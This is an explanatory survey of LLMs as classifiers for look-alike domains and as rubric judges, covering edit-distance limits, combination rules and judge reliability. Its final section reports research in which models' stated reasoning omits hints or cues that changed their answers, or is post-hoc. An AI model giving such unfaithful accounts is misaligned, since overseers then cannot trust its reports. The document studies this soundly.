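Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. If the one-word verdict that Welch asks for is the first token of the reply, the model has to do any calculation inside those layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can write down the value of one cell of the edit-distance table and read it back when it computes the next.

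*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer of constant size can solve a broad class of table-filling problems, including edit distance, if it writes out the intermediate values. The paper also proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, that transformers with a fixed number of layers can't directly answer some other problems at every length unless the network grows impractically fast. This second result covers arithmetic expressions, systems of equations and a problem about grammars, but not edit distance.

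For edit distance, the evidence against direct answers is experimental. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a million problems, with sequences averaging 12, 16 or 20 symbols. Some models learned to write out the whole edit-distance table, and others to give only the answer. A three-layer model that wrote out the table was almost perfect at every length. Models with three to five layers that answered directly did much worse, and their accuracy fell as the sequences grew. Across the four tasks in the study, the accuracy of direct answers was mostly below 60%. Each symbol was a number encoded as a single token, so the failures can't be explained by tokenization hiding the spelling.

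A model can take more steps either by writing them out or by repeating its internal computation. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, trained models to compute edit distance with different numbers of written steps. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with 8 steps to 87.5% with 32 and 94.8% with 64. They also trained a looped model, which runs its layers repeatedly on its own internal values without writing anything in between. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% with two passes to 90.7% with eight.

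The looped model needs fewer passes because many cells don't depend on one another. In the table for gogle and google, all the cells on a diagonal running from bottom left to top right can be filled in at the same time. The 30 cells inside the borders take only 10 rounds this way, and faster parallel methods exist. A large model might have enough layers for a calculation this short even when it answers in one word.

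A model could also find a small edit distance without filling in a table, by comparing how the two strings start and end. For example, "gogle" and "google" both start with "go" and end with "gle", which leaves one extra "o". The theory and experiments therefore don't prove that a model ignores the distance when it answers in one word, but they give good reason to doubt that it can compute an exact distance for longer or less similar names without intermediate steps.

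Many current models write out reasoning before the final answer, even when a prompt asks for just one word. Such a model has plenty of room to calculate the edit distance under Welch's format. The same prompt could therefore lead to a full calculation in one setup and none in another, and the final answer would look the same.

### Tests of edit distance itself

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this calculation directly on eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 200 pairs of English words and 200 pairs of random strings. The test supplied both strings, and the system prompt asked for the Levenshtein distance as a number, so the answer did not depend on a threshold. For the five models run in reasoning mode, the table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with four examples in the prompt, along with results on two easier tasks.

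| Model | Is this letter in the string? | How long is the string? | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 99.2 | 96.2 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 29.8 |

Qwen3.6-27B got the length of every string right but fewer than a third of the edit distances. These models evidently have access to a lot of information about letters, so most of the difficulty seems to be in carrying out the procedure. The comparison between words and random strings also supports this. Random strings break into shorter tokens (1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English words), which should make their letters easier to recover. Three of the five models computed distances better for random strings, but Gemma and Qwen did worse.

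Having room to reason didn't ensure correct answers either. DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote an average of 1,555 tokens of reasoning on each edit-distance problem, which is ample for most pairs of words, but still got more than half of the problems wrong. Turning reasoning on made little difference to Gemma or Qwen, which scored 37.5% and 32.8% without it. That comparison is weak, however, because the study's records show an average of zero reasoning tokens for Gemma even in reasoning mode. They also show zero for GPT-OSS-20B on this task, so they don't show why that model did so much better.

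For most of the models, accuracy rose a lot when Larni and colleagues accepted answers that were off by one. A rough distance may be enough to tell a near copy from an unrelated name, but with a threshold of one or two edits, an error of one can reverse the verdict. Qwen's answers were too low by 0.85 on average, which would make names look more alike than they are and produce false alarms.

These pairs were probably harder than typical look-alike domains, which are often only an edit or two from the original. Larni and colleagues also tested no frontier models, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably do much better. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model and still reached 89%, so the calculation does not require enormous scale. But an 11% error rate is high for a calculation that a few lines of code can do without errors, and Larni and colleagues recommend using an ordinary software library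 for it.

### Computing the distance in code

A developer who follows this advice needs a list of protected domains. For each new domain, a program computes the distance to every entry and keeps the nearest. It can then tell the model that the new domain is gogle.com, the nearest listed domain is google.com, and the Damerau-Levenshtein distance is 1. The model no longer has to recall the second string, work out how either domain is spelled, or fill in a table. It can be used for questions that are hard to put into code, such as whether an added word is deceptive or whether two similar names belong to separate businesses.

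Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, describe a deployed system with a similar division of labour. The system, called TypoSmart in an earlier version, protects collections of software packages from attackers who publish malware under names that resemble those of popular packages. For example, a programmer who wants "crypto" might install a malicious package whose name is missing one letter.

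The system first decides which packages are worth imitating, mostly by download count. On NPM, a large collection of JavaScript packages, the cut-off is 5,000 downloads a week. Code then searches for popular names within a Levenshtein distance of two from the name being checked. It also compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent names so that similar names get similar numbers, and keeps pairs with a similarity of at least 0.93. The two nearest matches go through further checks. Ordinary code does some of these, such as checking whether a match shares a maintainer with the package. For others, a language model reads the package's description, for example to judge whether its purpose is clearly different.

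Edit distance and embeddings each catch similar names that the other misses. The names "xml" and "yml" are one edit apart, but their embeddings have a similarity of only 0.7, well below the cut-off. Attackers imitated the package "bz2file" with the name "bzip", which is four edits away but related in meaning. On 1,239 real attacks, edit distance alone found 80% and the embeddings found 90%. Edit distance wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless pairs, and the embeddings flagged about 4%. But the harmless pairs were random combinations of unrelated names, which are much easier to tell apart than real packages with similar names.

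The company that deployed the system had previously used a Levenshtein check alone and found its false alarm rate unacceptable. Jiang and colleagues report that their additional checks reduced the rate from 77% to 13%. In its first three months of use, the system found 301 packages that analysts confirmed as attacks. These results support using exact distances to find candidates, but they also show that a small distance alone is poor evidence of an attack.

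Speed is another reason to use code. In the TypoSmart version, comparing one new NPM name with 36,333 popular packages took 2.87 seconds. The later GPT-4o checks on the few remaining matches took 11.3 seconds. Asking a language model to compare each new name with all 36,333 would be far slower and more expensive, even if its arithmetic were perfect.

The system's code applies the distance limit before the language model is involved, so the system doesn't show how well a model uses a distance that a program has calculated for it. Code is usually the better choice for a fixed limit, since a rule such as flagging every name within two edits doesn't need a model. Including the distance in the prompt is more useful when it is only one of several considerations, but the developer then has to check that the model takes it into account.

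Someone also has to maintain the list, and code will miss imitations of any brand not on it. A developer could combine the two methods by computing exact distances for listed brands and relying on the model's recall for the rest.

### Testing whether the instruction has any effect

Welch compared several models using the prompt but reported no results for a version without the distance instruction. A tester could make that comparison by deleting the lines about edit distance, running both versions on the same domains, and counting the verdicts that change in each direction. Some verdicts may change by chance, so the tester also needs to run the original prompt twice and count how many differ.

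Welch's prompt includes gogle.com and google.com as an example of an omitted letter, so a model could classify gogle.com correctly from the example even after the tester deleted the edit-distance instruction. Testing with domains that aren't in the prompt avoids this problem. Genuine domains should make up a good part of the test set, since a distance instruction might cause false alarms as well as catch more attacks.

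If adding the edit-distance instruction changes almost no verdicts, it adds little for those domains, though the model might be comparing spellings without being told to. If it changes many, the model may be computing distances, or the extra text about edits may make it more likely to flag any domain. The tester has to vary both the true edit distance and the rule to tell these explanations apart.

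An invented brand is best for this test, because the model can't recognise its imitations from memory. Suppose the prompt lists brimvok.com as the only genuine domain and tells the model to ignore the ending and answer True if a different name is within a stated distance of "brimvok". The table shows the right answers under three versions of the rule. All the names have seven letters, so comparing lengths doesn't help.

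| Name | Levenshtein, at most 1 | Damerau-Levenshtein, at most 1 | Levenshtein, at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| brimvak | True | True | True |
| birmvok | False | True | True |
| brimzak | False | False | True |
| brinzak | False | False | False |

The middle two rows are the most informative. The correct answer for birmvok changes when the rule changes from Levenshtein to Damerau-Levenshtein, although the name and the limit stay the same. A model that judges by general resemblance will give the same answer under all three rules, so it will be wrong at least once. A real test would need many invented brands, with names of different lengths, to rule out lucky guesses.

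Wrong answers could still mean either that the model miscalculated the distance or that it calculated the distance correctly but didn't apply the limit. To find out which, the tester can repeat the test with the correct distance, computed in code, included in each message. If the answers then follow the limit, the arithmetic was the problem, and the developer can fix it with a few lines of code. If they still don't, the model is failing to apply a simple numerical rule.

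## How several criteria become one verdict

Even with the edit distance computed in code, Welch's detector still needs a rule for combining its seven patterns and its structural checks.

### Four ways to combine checks

One option is to flag an item if any check fires. This catches a lot, but the false alarms add up. Suppose each of seven checks wrongly fires on 3% of innocent domains, independently of the others. An innocent domain passes all seven with probability 0.97⁷, or 0.808, so the rule wrongly flags about 19% of innocent domains. If 50 of 10,000 newly registered domains are look-alikes and the rule catches them all, it also flags about 1,900 innocent domains, so its precision is below 3%.

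Spelling checks are rarely independent, because one odd name can set off several of them. If all seven fired on the same innocent domains, the combined false-positive rate would stay at 3%. The rate would be highest, at 21%, if no two checks fired on the same innocent domain.

An "all" rule flags an item only if every check fires. With seven independent checks, it raises almost no false alarms, but it also misses almost every item it should flag. A domain that drops a letter from a brand name usually doesn't also contain the full name plus an extra word, so few look-alikes would match all seven of Welch's patterns.

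A weighted sum is more flexible. Let *c*ⱼ be 1 if check *j* fires and 0 if it doesn't, and give each check a weight *w*ⱼ. The program flags the item if

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₇*c*₇ ≥ *t*.

If every weight is 1, a threshold *t* of 1 is equivalent to the "any" rule and a threshold of 7 to the "all" rule. A threshold of 2 cuts false alarms in the example from 19% to 1.7% but misses every look-alike that triggers only one check.

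Some policies can't be written as a weighted sum. Suppose a developer wants to flag names when checks A and B both fire, or when C and D both fire, but not when only A and C fire or only B and D. The weights of A and B must then add up to at least the threshold *t*, as must those of C and D, so all four weights total at least 2*t*. But A and C must add up to less than *t*, and so must B and D, which is impossible because the same four weights would then total less than 2*t*.

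With ordered rules, a program goes down a list and stops at the first rule that applies, so exceptions can go at the top. The table shows the results of all four methods on imitations of brimvok, the invented brand from the edit-distance test. The three checks are for a name one edit away (weight 2), the brand name plus an added word (weight 2), and a digit in place of a letter (weight 1). The threshold is 3. The ordered list starts with an exception for domains that the company owns, then flags any other domain that sets off a check.

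| Name | Checks that fire | Any | All | Weighted sum | Ordered rules | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| br1mvok | one edit, digit | True | False | True | True | True |
| brimvok-login | added word | True | False | False | True | True |
| brimvok2, owned by the company | one edit | True | False | False | False | False |
| brimvox, a separate business | one edit | True | False | False | True | False |

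Every method gets at least one name wrong, and the ordered list does better than "any" only because it uses information about ownership. The developer has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. If the prompt doesn't specify how to combine the checks, the model might combine them differently from one domain to the next.

### Comparing a verdict with its criteria

Most research on this problem concerns language models that act as judges, scoring other models' answers with a rubric (a list of criteria, often with scoring levels). In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called schematic adherence, which estimates how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria account for its overall verdict.

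For item *i*, let *f*ᵢ₁ to *f*ᵢₖ be the judge's scores on *k* criteria and *o*ᵢ its overall verdict as a number. A regression finds the weights β that bring the predicted verdict

*ô*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*f*ᵢ₁ + … + βₖ*f*ᵢₖ

as close as possible to the real one across all items. The fit is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*o*ᵢ − *ô*ᵢ)² / Σ(*o*ᵢ − *ō*)²,

where *ō* is the average verdict. An *R*² of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they predict no better than the average does. Feuer and colleagues also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, which can capture a judge that gives credit for style only when the answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two *R*² values.

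Here is an invented example with two criteria.

| Item | Correctness | Style | Overall verdict | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Poem B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Factual answer C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Poem D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have the same criterion scores, so any formula based on those scores has to predict the same verdict for both, and the best prediction is 4. Each prediction in the table is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The verdicts average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 8. *R*² is therefore 1 − 4/8, or 0.5.

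Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply.

| Judge | Schematic adherence (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with written-out reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without | 0.39–0.40 |
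| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with written-out reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 0.10–0.13 |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) gives the range as 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Both numbers come from the 2025 study rather than a new test, and the lower one applies only when DeepSeek's written-out reasoning is off. All of these judges are now old.

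### What a low R² can mean

A judge could follow the rubric and still get a low *R*², because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task before giving a verdict. The invented judge above decides by correctness for factual answers and by style for poems. All four of its verdicts follow from its criterion scores, yet its *R*² is only 0.5. Feuer and colleagues mostly interpret their results as showing that the judges ignored the rubric. They describe a way to fit separate weights to groups of similar questions, which would be a fairer test, but the figures in the table use one formula for all questions.

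When a program couldn't extract a score from a model's reply, it recorded "no preference". This happened to about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the two settings that Feuer and colleagues highlight, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Replacing real scores with a default can weaken the link between the criteria and the verdict, so part of the gap between these two models may come from how they format their replies.

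A high *R*² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that forms a general impression and then gives every criterion a matching score would have an *R*² near 1. Something like this may have happened, since the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. The measure also doesn't check whether the criterion scores are right, so a judge that is wrong about correctness can still score well on schematic adherence.

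*The Granularity Gap* (2026) checks how much of the variation in one score any formula based on another could explain, using newer judges that rated answers for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. DeepSeek V4 Flash's refusal score, which recorded whether an answer refused or complied, explained 39.7% of the variation in its sycophancy scores. No function of the refusal score could have explained more than 41.5%, so a better formula would have added at most 1.8 percentage points. This compares one criterion with another rather than with an overall verdict, but calculating the same ceiling would help interpret low schematic adherence. If the ceiling is much higher than *R*², the regression may have the wrong form.

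If a developer writes the combination rule into the prompt, a program can apply it to the judge's answers on each criterion and count how often the result differs from the judge's verdict, so the developer doesn't need a regression.

### Renumbering the levels

Adding up scores only makes sense if the numbers have the meanings given in the rubric. In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues tested whether they do in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale. The original rubric has "5 = Excellent" and the reversed one has "1 = Excellent", with the same criteria. On a five-point scale, a program converts a reversed score *s* back to the original scale as 6 − *s*. A judge that goes by the meanings should give the same grade with either rubric after this conversion.

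To allow for run-to-run noise, Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. They subtracted the agreement between the original and reversed rubrics from the agreement between the two original runs. The table shows the results in percent for SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries scored for coherence, consistency and relevance. The differences may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Judge | Two identical runs agree | Original and reversed agree | Difference |
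|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1 | 65.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 80.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 4.2 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 appear about equally reliable under the reversed rubric. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the rubric is unchanged, so reversing the scale accounts for most of its disagreement, while GPT-5.4 is less consistent even without the reversal. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the difference between disagreement under reversal and disagreement on repeated scoring was above 2 points in 30 of 35 cases, and in 25 of those the confidence interval was entirely above zero.

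This resembles the swapped codebooks, since a high number usually means "good" and the reversed rubric contradicts that. But the reversed rubric is less likely to look like a mistake, because it defines each level and some real scales, such as German school grades, use 1 as the best mark. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the reversed rubrics, and some would surely misapply them too.

Six of the seven judges changed least on consistency (whether a summary's claims follow from the source text) and most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when a judge can check them against something other than its own impression, though they note exceptions.

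Averaging the original score with the converted one brought judges' scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but it doubles the number of calls. Changes to the scale other than reversal also matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a test of ten reasoning models, changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

### One check per call or several

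Yes-or-no checks avoid numbered levels. Peng, Qi and colleagues released RuVerBench in June 2026 to test how well judges handle these checks (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*). Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with a research report or a transcript of an AI agent writing code, and the judge decides whether the text meets the criterion. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the transcripts 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled all the items and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

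The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Random guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

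The best models are close to the human annotators, and newer models have come out since. The comparison probably overstates the annotators' performance a little, because their own labels were the starting point for the final ones.

Peng and colleagues found that judges often accept partial evidence as enough or add requirements that aren't in the criterion. In one simplified case, the criterion is whether a coding assistant avoids revealing its system prompt. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses but mentions a hidden rule against exposing secrets, which reveals part of the prompt. The judge still marks the criterion as met because the refusal was right. It seems to have judged the assistant's general conduct instead of whether it revealed the prompt.

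Putting several criteria in one call saves money, because the model reads the long text only once. Peng and colleagues compared this with making a separate call for each criterion, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. For research reports, the differences were small and went in both directions. For coding transcripts, every model did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. A coding judge has to find evidence scattered over a very long transcript, so this loss may not occur when a model classifies a domain name of a dozen characters. The order of criteria within a call could also matter, as the order of entries in a codebook did.

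Repeating each check and taking the majority answer helped, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. *The Granularity Gap* found that about a third of the variation in its judges' votes was noise. Only 46% of that noise came from repeated runs of the same judge. Roughly half came from differences between judges, which repeating one judge's checks doesn't reduce.

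### Good verdicts with missing indicators

A classifier can usually reach the right verdict while missing much of the evidence on a checklist. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Gap* (February 2026) with malicious software packages, a problem close to typosquatting. They gave 13 language models the source code of Python packages. One task was to judge whether a package was malicious, and the other was to identify which of 47 indicators it contained, such as code that sends stolen data to an outside server.

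GPT-4.1's F1 was about 0.99 on the overall verdict but around 0.58 on the indicators, roughly 41% lower. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models detect malicious packages well but lack the depth to identify precisely what is wrong with them.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The full collection had 4,070 packages, but the sample for the overall verdict contained only 10 malicious and 93 harmless ones, so missing one malicious package lowers the F1 for that class from 1 to about 0.95. Ryan and colleagues also chose the shortest harmless packages that had at least 20 lines of code, so the models didn't have to judge large, complicated programs that look suspicious but are harmless. Choosing among 47 labels is also harder than answering yes or no, even for a model that understands the code equally well in both tasks.

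The number of indicators per case could also explain much of the gap. The malicious packages average eight annotated indicators each. If a model had a one-half chance of noticing each indicator independently, it would miss all eight in only 1 of 256 packages with that many. Under an "any" rule, it could catch almost every malicious package while overlooking half of the evidence. A look-alike domain may contain only one clue, so a model with the same weakness would miss far more of them.

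The gap still matters to a security team that wants to know what a package does or to block one particular behaviour, because the team also needs the answers on the indicators to be right.

### Cheaper judges with the same errors

Checking each criterion separately requires more answers, which raises the price. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested decision models as a cheaper alternative to LLMs in autumn 2026. A decision model reads an item and a list of questions, then returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Their paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 item-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks.

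Each decision model did significantly worse than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric at once. Many of the other comparisons were too uncertain to show that the two were equally good. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev answered everything for about six cents.

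Both kinds of judge also made many of the same errors. When Jev was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. So sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but hardly improved accuracy, adding at most 2.7 points over the best single judge even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the cut-off using the right answers.

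The shared errors were clearest on criteria with several levels. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. For essays by English learners, Jev matched the raters' level 13.4% of the time, Luna 14.1% and DeepSeek 15.0%, while individual raters matched their colleagues' average 51.4% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten conventions among the raters could produce this pattern. People who grade learners' essays may share a sense of how many mistakes a middling essay contains that isn't written in the rubric. Tai and Li found the same difficulty with outside coders who had only the published codebook. But the judges read new versions of the rubrics rather than the raters' original instructions, so some of the gap may come from differences in the text. The Decider matched the essay raters 47.1% of the time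 with the same rubric, so the missing conventions can't make the task impossible for every model.

Peng and colleagues' results also suggest that judges share more errors than chance would produce, although the overlap looks low. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, independent errors at similar rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. A second opinion seems more useful for clear yes-or-no criteria than for levels that depend on a rater's habits, because two judges who agree on a level may just lack the same convention.

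### Combining the answers in code

The usual remedy is to have the model judge each criterion separately and let a program combine the results. In Welch's detector, the model would answer only the questions that are hard to answer with code, and a program would then apply ordered rules like those for brimvok.

The program always applies the combination rule correctly, and the developer can see which check led to a verdict. To change the policy on hyphenated names, the developer edits one line instead of adding a sentence to the prompt and hoping it outweighs the old ones. Asking the model for a single verdict with an explanation would take less compute, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the verdict.

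Asking seven questions separately takes seven calls, though Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises by much less than the number of calls. A decision model can answer all seven in one request. Its probabilities can also preserve information that yes-or-no answers lose. If each of seven checks has a 10% chance of applying, a program that rounds every answer to "no" will pass the domain. But if the probabilities are accurate and independent, the chance that at least one check applies is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

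Asking about each criterion separately doesn't prevent errors on the individual checks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge answers to health questions on one criterion at a time. They then reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge is small and old, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, some of which may have been faulty despite a manual check. A current model should do much better. The test is still useful because a developer can reverse any check in a prompt and count how often the verdict flips.

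Even good judges make enough mistakes for the combination rule to matter. Suppose a judge wrongly answers yes to 5.3% of unmet criteria, which is roughly the error rate of the best model on RuVerBench's research reports. If the errors were independent, a rule that flags an item when any of seven criteria gets a yes would wrongly flag 32% of the items that meet none of them. Checks on a short domain name should be easier, but the developer has to measure each check's false alarm rate before choosing a rule.

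Those rates can change with the prompt or model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, detailed prompts made judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient on a yes-or-no task, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy rarely changed much. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores a great deal but left the ranking of the tested models largely the same. A threshold chosen for scores from one long prompt covering all the criteria may therefore be wrong when each criterion is scored in a separate call.

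Separate checks can also miss evidence that isn't on the list. GPT-4.1 classified packages far better than it identified indicators, so a program that combined its indicator answers might do worse than the model's direct verdict, depending on the rule. A developer can collect both the combined and direct verdicts and read the items where the two disagree. Some will contain an error on a single check, and others will contain a clue that the checklist should have included.

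## What a model's stated reasons show about the rules it used

A developer can ask the model which rule led to a verdict after removing the line in Welch's prompt that forbids explanations. For paypa1.com, the model's explanation would probably be that the digit 1 replaces an l and that the name is one edit from paypal.com. This describes the domain correctly, but it may not describe how the model arrived at True. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

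### Reasoning before the verdict and explanation after it

Let *s* be the system prompt, *x* the item, *v* the verdict and *e* an explanation written after it. The model generates them in order, so their joint probability is

*P*(*v* | *s*, *x*) × *P*(*e* | *s*, *x*, *v*).

The explanation doesn't appear in the first factor, so it can't have influenced the verdict. The model produced it by predicting what text would follow that verdict. A model that answered True based on a general impression could still find a matching pattern afterwards in Welch's list of seven.

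The request for an explanation is part of *s*, however, so it can change the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt such explanations. A developer who turns on explanations to investigate a classifier may be studying one that behaves slightly differently from the original.

If the model writes its reasoning *r* first, the order is reversed:

*P*(*r* | *s*, *x*) × *P*(*v* | *s*, *x*, *r*).

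When a model reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict can depend on the reasoning, and for an edit-distance calculation it often has to. On easier tasks, the model may settle on an answer before it writes anything. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) studied small models trained to reason before judging whether a message is harmful. Regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. This alone is weak evidence that the models decided early, since correct reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. But Na could also read the verdict from the model's internal activity near the start of the reasoning.

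*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. The researchers read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the reasoning began, then altered that activity, which changed the answer. When they pushed models towards wrong answers, some of the reasoning contained false premises, and some reached conclusions that didn't follow.

### Planting a cue

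The standard way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. For example, a developer could run 100 domains through a detector twice, the second time with a note that a colleague thinks the domain is genuine.

| | Explanation mentions the note | Explanation omits it |
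|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 15 | 5 |
| Verdict stayed the same | 8 | 72 |

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the change exactly when the change altered the decision, which is true of 87 cases here. A related measure is the correlation between influence and mention:

(15 × 72 − 5 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 23 × 77) = 0.62.

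A model that mentioned the note in every explanation would acknowledge it for all 20 changed verdicts, but readers couldn't use the explanations to tell those 20 from the other 80.

Most published figures cover only the top row. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause. In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, attaching six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long, careful-looking explanation wasn't evidence of a faithful one.

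Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer.

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
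| Metadata lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more generous, so the difference isn't good evidence of progress. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. A second method, which accepted certain keywords as acknowledgment, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Models often mentioned the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion had decided the answer.

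Many applications keep only the final reply, which is even less informative. Keyword matching found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt instructed them to select one answer, which gave little reason to discuss hints in the reply.

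A stricter test checks whether the reasoning records a decision to act on the cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions along with information about the user's preferences, such as political leanings. These cues appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and they either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw emails or browsing histories.

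All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues added a system prompt that told the models to give the source of each piece of relevant information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user cues on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence from user cues rose. Models therefore don't reliably follow a written rule to explain their answers faithfully.

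These were questions of opinion, where models may be more prone to pleasing the user than in classification. The result on inferred cues is still a concern for classifiers, because the verdict often depends on a cue the model has to infer from the item.

Cue tests also focus mainly on influences that the explanation leaves out. A classifier may more often make the opposite error and cite a rule that didn't affect its verdict, since it can quote any rule in the prompt.

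### Explanations as predictions

Even an imperfect explanation can be useful if it helps predict other verdicts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

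(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.25. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them.

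However, in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

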